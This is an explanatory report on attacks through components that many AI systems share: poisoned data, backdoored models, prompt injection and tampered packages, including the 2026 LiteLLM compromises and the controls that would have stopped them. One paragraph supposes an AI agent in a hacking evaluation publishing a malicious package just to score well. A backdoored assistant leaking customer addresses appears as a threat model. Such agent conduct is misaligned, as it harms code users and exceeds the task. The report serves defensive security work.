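# Attacks on the components that AI systems share, and defences built for deliberate attackers

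## What AI systems share, and why an attacker differs from an accident

Most organisations that run an AI system built only a small part of it. They start from a model that another company trained, add open-source software, download both from public websites, and often send their users' questions to a model on another organisation's computers. Thousands of other organisations use the same parts. These parts are called shared dependencies, meaning code, models, datasets or services that many separate systems rely on. An attacker who corrupts one can reach every system that uses it, and the measures that keep a system running through breakdowns and honest mistakes often do little to stop that attacker.

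Shared dependencies occur at several layers:

- Training data is the text, images or other examples from which a model learns. Many developers of language models have drawn on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.
- A pretrained model is one that its developer has already trained on general data and that other people adapt to their own purposes. Meta's Llama models are a familiar example.
- Software packages are ready-made pieces of code. Many developers build and train neural networks with the package PyTorch. Attackers have already compromised another popular one, LiteLLM, which passes requests to different companies' models.
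- A registry is a public site from which people download packages, models or add-ons for AI agents (programs in which a model acts through tools). Python programmers get most of their packages from the registry PyPI.
- A hosted model service runs a model on the provider's own machines and answers requests over the internet, as OpenAI does for the many applications that call its models.

The layers depend on one another. A company that buys from two hosted services to avoid depending on either may still depend on a single web archive and a single software package that both providers used.

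### The forms an attack takes

Five kinds of attack recur throughout the subject. They differ in what the attacker touches and when.

- Data poisoning means planting examples in training data in order to change what the trained model does. The attacker needs no access to the developer's computers, only to some source from which the developer collects data.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a rare word or a small pattern in an image, is present in the input. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor. Altering a finished model's weights (the numbers that training sets) is another. Ordinary tests tend to miss a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger.
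- An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The model itself is intact. Some of these inputs also fool models other than the one on which the attacker developed them, which researchers call transfer.
- Prompt injection is text, placed where a model will read it, that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The text might sit in a web page that an assistant summarises for its user.
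- Tampered code is ordinary software with malicious changes. It requires no knowledge of machine learning, and it runs with whatever permissions the surrounding program has.

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker, so security engineers begin with a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend. Someone who can edit a few public web pages could poison training data collected from them, while someone who has stolen a package maintainer's password can change code on every machine that installs the next version. Filtering the training data defends against the first attack but not the second.

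### One failure or a hundred

Suppose that 100 organisations each run an AI system, and that each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, usually no more than a few systems will fail in the same month. If all the failures come from one part that the systems share, either all 100 will fail in a given month or none will.

| | 100 independent systems | 100 systems with one shared part |
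|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nothing fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The expected number of failures is the same in both columns, so comparing averages does not distinguish the two arrangements. A typical month even makes the shared part look better, since 99 months in 100 pass without trouble. The arrangements differ in how much the number of failures varies. If each of *n* systems fails with probability *p*, and the failures of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is *np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). With 100 systems, a correlation of only 0.1 multiplies the variance by almost eleven.

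Even partial sharing makes it much more likely that all the systems will fail together. Suppose nine tenths of each system's risk comes from its own peculiarities and one tenth from a common component. The expected number of failures stays very close to one, but the chance that all 100 fail together is about 1 in 1,000, compared with practically zero for independent systems.

All of this assumes that failures happen by chance. The 1% figure was a frequency over ordinary months, so it no longer applies when an attacker can choose when the shared part fails. He can pick the weekend when the staff are away, or the day when an outage would do the most damage. He can also choose the inputs. An image classifier that misreads one photograph in a hundred is 99% accurate for the public, but close to 0% accurate for someone who has worked out which photographs it misreads and submits only those.

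Backups protect against independent failures, but not against an attack on a component they all share. If three machines each break down independently 1% of the time, all three will be down together one time in a million, so a spare or two is a cheap and effective answer to worn-out hardware. But three copies of the same poisoned model all give the same wrong answer, so a majority vote among them returns that answer too.

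### Networks that survive accidents and break under attack

An attacker can choose what to attack and when. How much he gains from choosing his target depends on how unevenly people rely on the different components. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) worked this out for communication networks in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. They generated two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the exponential network, every node has roughly the same number of links. In the scale-free network, the share of nodes with *k* links falls off as a power of *k*, so most nodes have very few links and a small number have a great many. A network becomes scale-free when new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, much as new software projects tend to adopt widely used packages.

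The three physicists then removed nodes, either at random, to imitate breakdowns, or in order from the best-connected downwards, to imitate an informed attacker. After each step they measured the network's diameter, defined as the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. Removing 5% of the nodes in the scale-free network at random left the diameter unchanged, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. Once the attack had removed about 18% of the nodes, the network broke into many isolated fragments. Random removal nearly always hits a node with few links, whose loss hardly affects the rest, while an attacker removes the few nodes that keep the network connected. In the exponential network, random and deliberate removals had about the same effect on the diameter, because no node mattered much more than any other.

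Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing a random 2.5% of them did not affect the diameter. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and the network broke into disconnected fragments when about 3% of the best-connected nodes were removed. A sample of the web with 325,729 pages fragmented at 6.7%. *Nature*, which published the article, later printed a one-page *Erratum* (2001), and anyone who needs the exact thresholds should check it.

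Later work narrowed these claims. Even tolerance of random loss has limits. In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues calculated that if each node of an Internet-like network has a 50% chance of deletion, only about a quarter of the surviving nodes remain joined in one large component. The model also contains only nodes and links. In a longer review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, Albert and Barabási write that robustness almost always has a dynamical side, but that they treat only the topology. This is a serious omission for the Internet. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* objects that maps of this kind leave out how the network detects a broken connection and reacts to it. Some of the nodes also stand for whole companies in a web of business relationships, and it is unclear what it would mean to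 "disable" one.

AI components also differ from these networks in how damage spreads. The physicists delete a node and check whether the others can still reach one another. An attacker who tampers with a popular package usually wants it to keep working, so that users keep installing it and the damage spreads along the links. The percentages above therefore do not apply to software registries or families of models. The point about selection still applies, so an engineer who has watched a system survive years of random faults has learned very little about what happens when someone attacks the most widely used component first.

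### The dispute over monoculture

A monoculture is a field planted with a single crop. In computing, the word means a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. People use it to describe two quite different worries.

One of them involves no attacker. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. It proves that a shared ranking algorithm can leave both firms with worse hires on average, even when it is more accurate than either firm's own judgement, because whichever firm chooses second must go further down the same list instead of forming a fresh opinion. The loss is about 4% in one of the paper's examples. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave. These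 results concern the quality of decisions, not security.

The security worry is older. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) criticised the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which by the figures it cites made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. (Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had already warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft.) The paper argued that systems survive failure through replication or diversity. Replication is cheap and well proven against random faults, but adding computers with the same vulnerability doesn't help against a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that can reach them all. For that case the paper recommended diversity, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government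 or a critical industry.

A 2004 post on the technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker gave two reasons why a common product suffers more from attacks. Attackers prefer to target it, and an infection spreads faster because each attempt is more likely to reach a machine that runs the product. The first reason applies fully to AI components. An attacker needs to find a way into a popular package or model only once, and can then use it against everyone who relies on that component.

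Critics replied that a common component also helps the defender, because experts can inspect it once and repair it once for everybody. RedMonk, an analyst firm, objected in *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) that a company with two operating systems has two sets of vulnerabilities to watch. Schneier, one of the seven authors, came to accept much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still held that monoculture is dangerous, but he thought one system locked down by experts was far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. He pointed out that the Storm worm had reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, since machines with the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and patches. He added that two varieties are hardly better than one, and that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts.

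Running a variety of systems helps a thief who needs only one way in, but hinders a saboteur who wants to take down a whole company at once. Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance of containing a hole that an attacker finds this year, and that the holes are independent. A company that runs one system everywhere has a 10% chance of losing all its machines. If it splits them evenly between two systems, the chance of losing at least half rises to 19%, and the chance of losing all of them falls to 1%. The expected loss is 10% of the machines either way. The calculation assumes that the holes are independent, which may not be true of two AI models trained on similar data.

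Part of the dispute goes away if variety adds no work for administrators. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, consider how attackers react to a defence and conclude that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible choice. Automated diversity means that the computer rearranges internal details of a program, such as where its pieces sit in memory, so that an attack tuned to one copy fails on the next while staff still manage a single product. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would add this kind of scrambling to Windows Vista, and Geer, who had lost his job after the 2003 report, spoke of "total vindication". Scrambled copies still share every mistake in the program's logic, however, and if an attacker puts malicious code into the program before it is scrambled,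 every copy will run that code.

Patching once for everybody works only if somebody finds the flaw before an attacker exploits it, a repair exists, and users install it. When the Slammer worm spread in 2003, the patch that would have stopped it was already six months old, but many machines still lacked it. Geer and colleagues explained that patches for Microsoft's products were arriving at a rate of one every six days, that many home users did not understand them, and that operators of critical infrastructure were afraid to install them without long testing.

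For AI components, the earlier steps are uncertain too. A reviewer can read source code line by line but cannot read the billions of numbers in a language model that way, so every user of a model may be trusting an inspection that nobody could carry out. Repairs are also harder to pass on, because a company that has further trained its own version of a faulty model must usually repeat that training on the corrected one. The channel that delivers repairs is also a shared dependency, and an attacker who controls it can send his own code to every careful user who installs updates on the day they appear.

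## Listing shared components and ranking them as an attacker would

An organisation that lists the parts of its AI systems can easily forget the channel that delivers its updates, because nobody chose it as a component. A safer rule is to list anything that would change what a system does, or what it reveals, if somebody altered it. For an application built on a language model, that gives at least six kinds of entry:

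- Software packages. Developers name the packages they want (direct dependencies), and the installer then adds whatever those packages need (indirect dependencies). The full list is in the lock file, where the installer records every package and version it chose.
- Models and their ancestors. Many companies fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of their own task. The entry should name the model they started from, that model's parent, and so on back to the first.
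- Datasets, with the places they came from.
- Tokenizers and chat templates. A tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces that a language model reads. A chat template arranges the instructions and messages of a conversation into one text. Both often sit in separate files beside the weights, so an attacker can change what a model reads without touching the model.
- Gateways. Programs such as LiteLLM, which stand between applications and model providers, hold the secret keys that the providers accept.
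- Cloud hosts and hosted services, including the ones that a supplier uses in turn.

The next step is to use the lists to count how many systems depend on each component. Suppose three applications use packages A, B and C respectively, and each of those packages installs package D. None of the developers chose D directly, but an attacker who controls D reaches all three applications.

### What a bill of materials records, and what it misses

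Software suppliers already exchange inventories of this kind, called software bills of materials (SBOMs). An SBOM is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, including the components inside those components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner bodies, says each entry should give the component's producer, name, version, licence and relationship to other components. It should also include identifiers for looking the component up in vulnerability databases, and a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file that changes with practically any change to the file. If any information is missing, whoever compiles the list should state whether it is unknown or being withheld.

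The list is most useful when someone announces a flaw. If a company's list is complete and does not include the faulty component, the company can conclude that the flaw does not affect it. It cannot rule out flaws in components the list omits, and CISA's rules allow authors to leave out files that are not code, even configuration files that matter for security. A list that follows the rules could therefore lack a chat template or a training dataset. Hosted services are even harder to list, because they change so often that a new list for every change might overwhelm both supplier and customer.

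In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed additional entries for AI in *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. For each model, the group asks for a hash, the training methods and the lineage, including any models the developer used for fine-tuning or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). For each dataset, it asks for the origin, the collection method and a hash. It also asks for a description of the external services a system calls. The entries are voluntary, and the group warns that an inventory does not provide security unless organisations connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

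The lineage entry depends on the developer's honesty. A company that trained its model on answers from a competitor's service, against that service's terms, has good reason to keep quiet, and the hash of the finished weights would not reveal it. Two models could then appear unrelated in their records and still share weaknesses. The G7 list also includes only the type of tokenizer, and it has no entry for chat templates or for how much a system may do without human approval. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding an entry on human approval, since it would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but left it out, noting that countries may handle this differently. The list therefore shows which components are present but much less about what each of them can access.

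Much of the information is also missing from the registries where models are published. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covered all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public registry of AI models. Only 67% had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the same registry, found that models with disclosed training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier research which found that dependencies among language models are often implicit and poorly tracked. Researchers are trying to fill the gaps from other evidence. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) starts from 1,048,575 entries on Hugging Face and combines the declared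 links between parent and child models with the configuration files that describe each model's architecture. This could recover a label that a developer forgot to add, but a matching architecture does not prove that one model was built from another, since two developers can train the same design from scratch.

### How concentrated the use of open models is

The most detailed public figures on reach also come from Hugging Face. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used the company's complete download logs from June 2020 to August 2025; four of the nine authors work there. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models but 97.6% of the downloads. They then took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. The same models recurred so often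 that the sample contained only 2,875 different models out of a possible 53,000. These models, about one in 650 on the site, received 49.6% of all downloads.

Downloads are spread across many models but are more concentrated among the accounts that publish them. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the most popular, DeepSeek-R1, had 2.8% of downloads. The top account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That account mostly republishes other developers' models in a form that runs on personal computers, so an attacker who took it over could replace files from many developers.

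An index of market power is a poor guide to security, because an attacker needs only one account and can choose the largest. Economists would call this market fairly open. Their usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 when there are many small firms. The ten largest accounts contribute 0.046 and the rest can add at most about 0.01, so this market is about as concentrated as one with 20 equal developers.

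How researchers count downloads also matters more for security than for economics. Many downloads of older models are automatic and don't reflect meaningful use. A popular program for running language models, for example, fetches a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test a change. To measure real popularity, Longpre and colleagues rank models only by downloads within a year of their creation. That is reasonable, but a defender should count later downloads too, because a machine that loads an old model every night is exposed to a tampered file whether or not anyone looks at the output.

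How to count downloads of adapted models also depends on the threat. If the worry is a tampered file, each download should count toward the account that serves the file, but for a flaw in the original weights, the base model's count should include downloads of all its descendants. Laufer and colleagues traced model families through the labels developers use to declare a model's parent. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations, but only 18 came directly from the base model. An inventory that looks only at each model's immediate parent would fail to link the other 128 to Granite 3.1.

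Download counts are only a rough measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, points out that a company can download a model once and serve a very large number of people from copies on its own machines, while automatic tests and bots download the same small model repeatedly. Still, the report finds similar trends in the other available usage data. Download counts are good enough to identify the most popular models, but a company cannot use them to work out how many of its own systems depend on one.

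An attack in September 2025 gave a rough measure of how widely a compromised software package can spread. It hit debug and chalk, two JavaScript packages that are not specific to AI. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* cites an estimate by the security firm Wiz that the malicious versions affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours. That is too little time for a defender to compile an inventory from scratch.

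### Who attacks, and what they want

Many attackers want money, and few things are easier to turn into money than passwords and access keys. A thief can sell them, run up computing costs on somebody else's account, or use them to enter another system. The machines that build and run AI applications hold many such keys, and a gateway may hold all of an organisation's keys to model providers.

Some states steal for money too. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, attributes the debug and chalk attack to a North Korean group with medium confidence. It also attributes to the group the compromise of the little-known package typo-crypto in March 2025 and of axios, which has more than 100 million downloads a week, in March 2026. The group gained access to debug, chalk and axios by deceiving trusted maintainers, then published malicious updates. Amazon's analysts think the group used typo-crypto to practise.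 They link the four cases through similar methods, reused code and the servers that controlled the malware. According to SC Media, Google had already attributed the axios attack to a North Korean group that overlaps with the one Amazon suspects.

Amazon judged that the group's motive was financial. The group picked popular packages that gave it potential access to thousands of organisations, and defenders have to anticipate that choice when they rank components. Other attackers would choose differently. A spy may care about only a single ministry, and somebody who wants language models to repeat a false claim has little use for passwords.

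Amazon's analysts also describe attackers who make inventories less reliable. Some split a malicious program among several packages, each of which looks harmless and might rank low if assessed alone. Others publish a clean package that fetches instructions from a server they control. They can later change those instructions to make every installed copy malicious without changing the version number or hash on the bill of materials. A third group maintains a useful package for weeks or months before abusing it, so a good record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

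The attacker may also be an AI agent. Developers test how well their agents can break into computers. During such a test, an agent with internet access could publish a malicious package or propose a harmful change to a public project, even if nobody asked it to target the people who use that code. It might do this only to get a high score on the test. The threat of prosecution would not deter it, and it could make many attempts with little effort. Defenders who plan only for thieves and spies might wrongly rule out attacks that profit nobody.

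### Writing down one complete threat model

A list of attackers is too general to test a defence against. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines more exact terms in its report AI 100-2. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists four goals for attacks on generative AI: making the system unavailable, making it produce the wrong output (a violation of integrity), extracting private information, and getting around restrictions on misuse. An attacker with white-box knowledge knows everything about the system, one with black-box knowledge knows almost nothing, and gray-box knowledge is anything in between.

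Take a shop whose customer assistant can look up orders. The shop fine-tuned an open base model, which it had downloaded from an account that republishes other developers' models. A threat model for a backdoor in that download could read as follows:

- Stage: the attacker alters the model before the shop downloads it, and uses the backdoor after the assistant goes into service.
- Goal: to make the assistant ignore its rules about whose orders it may reveal, and so obtain other customers' addresses. In NIST's terms this is a violation of integrity that leads to a compromise of privacy.
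- Capabilities: the attacker controls the weights of the published copy (model control) and can send messages to the assistant like any customer (query access). He cannot change the shop's own training examples or its software.
- Knowledge: he knows the base model completely but has not seen the shop's examples, which makes him a gray-box attacker.
- Budget: he can pay for enough computing to fine-tune one model, and can wait several months for someone to adopt it.
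- Outside this model: stolen staff passwords and malicious packages.

The budget line is an addition, since NIST has no category for what an attacker can spend. The last line follows the NIST report, which leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to conventional cybersecurity. That scope suits a taxonomy, but it would exclude the compromise of a company's gateway, so the company needs a separate threat model for that.

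Each line affects the choice of defence. Checking the shop's own training examples would not help, because the attacker never touches them. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either, and NIST cites experiments in which backdoors survived it. A hash from the original developer would expose an altered copy if the republished file is meant to be identical, but not if the account converts models to another format, since that changes the hash anyway. It is more dependable to have ordinary software check who is logged in and block access to anyone else's orders, which works even if nobody finds the trigger.

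### Ranking a gateway, a base model and a dataset

An attacker's interest in a component depends on its reach (how many systems use it), its privilege (what it can touch) and how easy it is to tamper with. Suppose a company runs 40 AI applications. Requests from 36 of them pass through one gateway, and 25 use fine-tuned copies of the same base model. A public web dataset was used to train that base model and probably also the hosted models that the other applications call. The table scores each factor from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiplies the scores, so that a component that is hard to alter doesn't rank high on reach alone.

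| Component | Reach | Privilege | Ease of tampering | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | 3: 36 applications | 3: holds the providers' keys and sees every request and answer | 2: requires a maintainer's account or a flaw in one of its packages | 18 |
| Web dataset | 3: probably all 40 | 1: acts only through models trained on it | 2: planting text is easy, but controlling its effect is not | 6 |
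| Base model | 2: 25 applications | 1: writes drafts that people check | 2: the company downloads a republished copy | 4 |

The scores are judgements, and a component with a product of 18 is not necessarily three times as dangerous as one with a product of 6. The scores are useful mainly for showing which facts would change the order. If the company lets its fine-tuned models send emails and run commands, the base model's privilege score rises from 1 to 3 and its product rises to 12, which puts it above the dataset even though the model itself has not changed. The privilege score therefore needs to be reviewed whenever somebody connects a model to a new tool.

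The dataset is the most exposed of the three. Some publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, not the content. NIST explains that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The attacker then has to wait until somebody trains a model on the new content, and cannot be sure of the result. A tampered gateway takes effect as soon as a company installs it, so a thief would choose the gateway. Somebody who wants coding assistants to recommend insecure code for years might prefer the dataset, because removing the text from the web does not change models already trained on it.

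The reach score in the table counts how many of the company's applications use a component, which determines how much damage the company would suffer from an attack on it. The score does not measure how likely an attack is, because attackers prefer components that many companies use. A package the company wrote for itself may run in all 40 applications and still interest only an attacker who wants to harm this company.

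### Why guarding the top of the list every day is a mistake

A defender who ranks components is tempted to spend all his effort on the first one. Suppose three components serve 500, 400 and 100 different systems, and the security team can inspect one component each day. Inspection stops any fault or attack on that component. If an uninspected component fails, so do all the systems it serves.

If faults are random and equally likely in each component, the team should always guard the first one. The expected loss is then (0 + 400 + 100)/3, or about 167 systems per fault. But an attacker who knows this will attack the second component and take down 400 systems.

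The team can do better by choosing at random each day. Let *p* be the probability that it guards the first component and 1 − *p* the probability that it guards the second. An attack on the first component succeeds when the team is guarding the second, so the attacker's expected gain is 500(1 − *p*). An attack on the second brings him 400*p*. Raising *p* makes the first component less attractive and the second more so, and the attacker will take whichever is better. His best option is therefore worth least when the two are equal:

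500(1 − *p*) = 400*p*, which gives *p* = 5/9, or about 0.556.

The team guards the second component with the remaining probability of 0.444, so the attacker can expect to gain 222 systems by attacking either the first or the second. The third would yield only 100, even unguarded. Guarding it on some days would leave one of the others less protected and raise the attacker's best result above 222. If a fault hit one of the three at random instead, the expected loss would be (222 + 222 + 100)/3, or about 181 systems.

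| Guarding rule | Expected loss from a random fault | Expected loss to an attacker who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first component | 167 | 400 |
| Each component with probability 1/3 | 222 | 333 |
| First with probability 5/9, second with 4/9 | 181 | 222 |

The team loses about 15 more systems per random fault, but reduces the worst an informed attacker can do by 178 systems. Game theorists call this kind of problem a security game. The gain depends entirely on the attacker not knowing today's draw, though he may know the probabilities. If he can see which component the team is guarding, he attacks the larger of the other two and the expected loss is 444 systems, which is worse than under the fixed routine. The same happens if he can attack the first two components at once.

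The calculation also assumes that the team knows how many systems depend on each component. Suppose the third component actually serves 600, because many applications install it indirectly and the inventory missed them. The team never guards it, so an attacker with a more accurate count takes all 600. With the correct numbers, the team could have limited the attacker to about 324 by dividing its days among all three components. An error in the inventory can therefore do more damage than a bad guarding rule.

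An attacker who doesn't know the draw can expect at most 222 from a single attack, whether or not he chooses rationally. A patient attacker is a bigger problem. If failed attempts carry no penalty and the team learns nothing from them, he can attack the first component every day and have a 95% chance of finding it unguarded within five days.

Perfect inspection is the least realistic assumption. If the team stops only half of the attacks on the component it guards, its best strategy is to guard the first component two days in three, and the attacker's expected gain rises to 333. A weaker check that covers every component may then be the better choice. An automatic scan that runs on all three components every day and stops 60% of attacks would limit the attacker's expected gain to 200, which is less than he would gain against perfect inspection of one component a day, as long as he cannot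 learn in advance which attacks the scan misses.

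## Installing software packages that everyone uses

In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds an organisation's keys to many model providers. In March they stole a token that let them upload files under LiteLLM's name. In October an attacker took over the project's release process, which then built and signed the malicious version. By then LiteLLM had adopted most of the safeguards that experts recommended after the March attack, so the two attacks are a good test of what each safeguard can do.

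Similar attacks had hit AI software before. In December 2022, people who installed the nightly test version of PyTorch with pip, Python's standard installer, received a malicious package from PyPI that had the same name as one of PyTorch's components. In December 2024, attackers exploited the automated build process of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, to publish versions that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

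All these attacks depend on how installers choose what to download. A developer usually asks for a package by name, perhaps with a range of acceptable versions. The installer picks the newest version in that range, and does the same for every indirect dependency. So a new release can reach thousands of machines within minutes, without their users deciding to update.

### March: a stolen publishing token

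LiteLLM's developers checked their code with Trivy, an open-source security scanner. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, whose maker, Aqua Security, had not replaced all the credentials stolen from it earlier. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three weaknesses that turned this into an attack on LiteLLM's users. The build process did not specify a fixed version of Trivy. Every step of the build ran in one shared environment, and that environment contained the long-lived credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM, so the scanner could read them.

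On 24 March the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, with no matching releases in LiteLLM's public source code. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway server. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file, which Python executes whenever it starts, so a machine could be infected even if nobody used LiteLLM on it. Both versions collected cloud credentials, passwords and other keys and sent them to the attackers. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, the security firm Hudson Rock later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

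A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Each infected Python process started another, which ran the startup file again, and an engineer at the company FutureSearch saw a laptop freeze under 11,000 processes. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the investigation, which the engineer carried out with the AI assistant Claude Code. The assistant first diagnosed the processes as harmless. FutureSearch's project was limited to older versions of LiteLLM, but the engineer's code editor had launched a separate tool that also needed LiteLLM and had no such limit. That tool downloaded version 1.82.8 six minutes after the upload.

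Accounts differ widely on how long the malicious versions were available. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocks further downloads. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25 UTC. The 11:25 end time, which nobody seems to have explained, is almost certainly wrong, because FutureSearch's engineer downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58 and reported it straight afterwards. PyPI puts the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from the first upload at 10:39, that is also 11:58, and the quarantine was at 13:11. A timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38.

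The wrong end time also explains much of the difference in download counts. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads up to 11:25, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. A company that checked only the installations it made before 11:25 would have missed more than an hour and a half of exposure.

### How many users take whatever is newest

PyPI's count allows a rough estimate of how many installations automatically take the latest version. Dividing 119,000 downloads by 152 minutes gives about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally had 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. If the total rate was normal during the attack, then

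780 / 1,700 ≈ 46%

of installations took a malicious version, and the rest had presumably fixed or limited the version they would accept. PyPI itself gives a range of 40–50%.

The weakest part of this estimate is the normal rate, which is an average that includes nights and weekends. The attack took place on a Tuesday, during working hours in Europe. If LiteLLM normally had 2,500 downloads a minute at that time, the share would fall to 31%. There may also be fewer victims than the 119,000 downloads suggest, because an automated build may download the same package every time it runs.

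Libraries were much more exposed than this. FutureSearch examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that directly depend on LiteLLM and found that 2,054 of them, or 88%, would have accepted a malicious version. Library authors normally allow a range of versions because two libraries can't be installed together if one requires version 1.80.0 of a package and the other requires 1.81.0. Whoever builds the final application has to choose the exact versions.

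### October: a malicious release from the official pipeline

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a private repository and started signing its container images, which are ready-to-run copies of a program and everything it needs. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish a release.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a mistake on 27 May, when a configuration file in one of LiteLLM's public repositories exposed the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform, where he found a GitHub token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's organisation. The platform needed a token only to propose code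 changes, but this one carried all of the owner's rights. GitHub also does not require a second login factor when someone uses such a token to make sensitive changes.

From there the attacker obtained the tokens of two more engineers. He tried to change the releaser, the private repository that controls how LiteLLM builds and publishes its software, so that it would take the source code from his own repository. The approval rules blocked the change, so he used the owner's token to switch them off and then made it.

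The last obstacle was that an engineer normally had to start each release and the account on the office laptop had to approve it. That week, however, LiteLLM was temporarily letting any engineer approve a release that another had started, to deliver bug fixes faster. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October and stayed there for 104 minutes. The malicious container images were available for 154 minutes, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. The malware again used Python's startup files, so even running pip to look for the bad version set it off. Researchers at the security firm Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the theft, according to Help Net Security, and checking whether they gave access to AI models.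 (Early reports suggested that he had got in through a recently patched vulnerability. Jensen and Wang's later account replaces that explanation.)

### Which controls would have worked

The table assumes that each control was in place before the attack.

| Control | How it works | March | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | The installer accepts only the exact files that the application's developers have recorded | Stops it | Stops it |
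| Three-day cooldown | The installer ignores releases less than three days old | Stops it | Stops it for packages, but not for container images |
| Trusted Publishing | PyPI accepts uploads from a named build process, which receives a short-lived token | Stops it if the scanner runs separately from publishing | Fails, because the attacker controlled that process |
| Provenance attestation | A signed record shows which source and build process produced a file | Helps only if users reject files without a record | Exposes the container image, but probably not the package |
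| Two-person approval | One person starts a release and another approves it | Fails, because the upload bypassed the release process | Fails, because the attacker had two people's tokens |
| Least privilege | Each program and account has only the access it needs | Stops it if the scanner cannot read publishing credentials | Probably stops it, because a limited token could not have changed the releaser |

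The first two controls are the only ones in the table that users can apply without help from LiteLLM. Both work without anyone having to judge whether a release is malicious.

### Locking versions

Pinning means fixing the exact version of a component. A lock file does this for a whole application, and a good one also records each file's hash. The hash matters because a version number does not verify a file's contents. PyPI warns that a common pip command that lists installed packages and their versions does not produce a real lock file, because the list contains no hashes.

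The October attack showed the weakness of tags. For about two and a half hours, LiteLLM's container image tags, such as "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to the malicious image. A company that downloaded its usual tag during that time got malware without changing its settings, but if it had specified the image by its hash, it would have received the same image as the day before.

If LiteLLM had locked Trivy to a version from before the tampering in March, the malicious scanner would never have run in its build process. Locked dependencies did protect LiteLLM's official container image, and LangWatch's *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability* (2026) credits lock files with keeping the malicious release out of the company's products.

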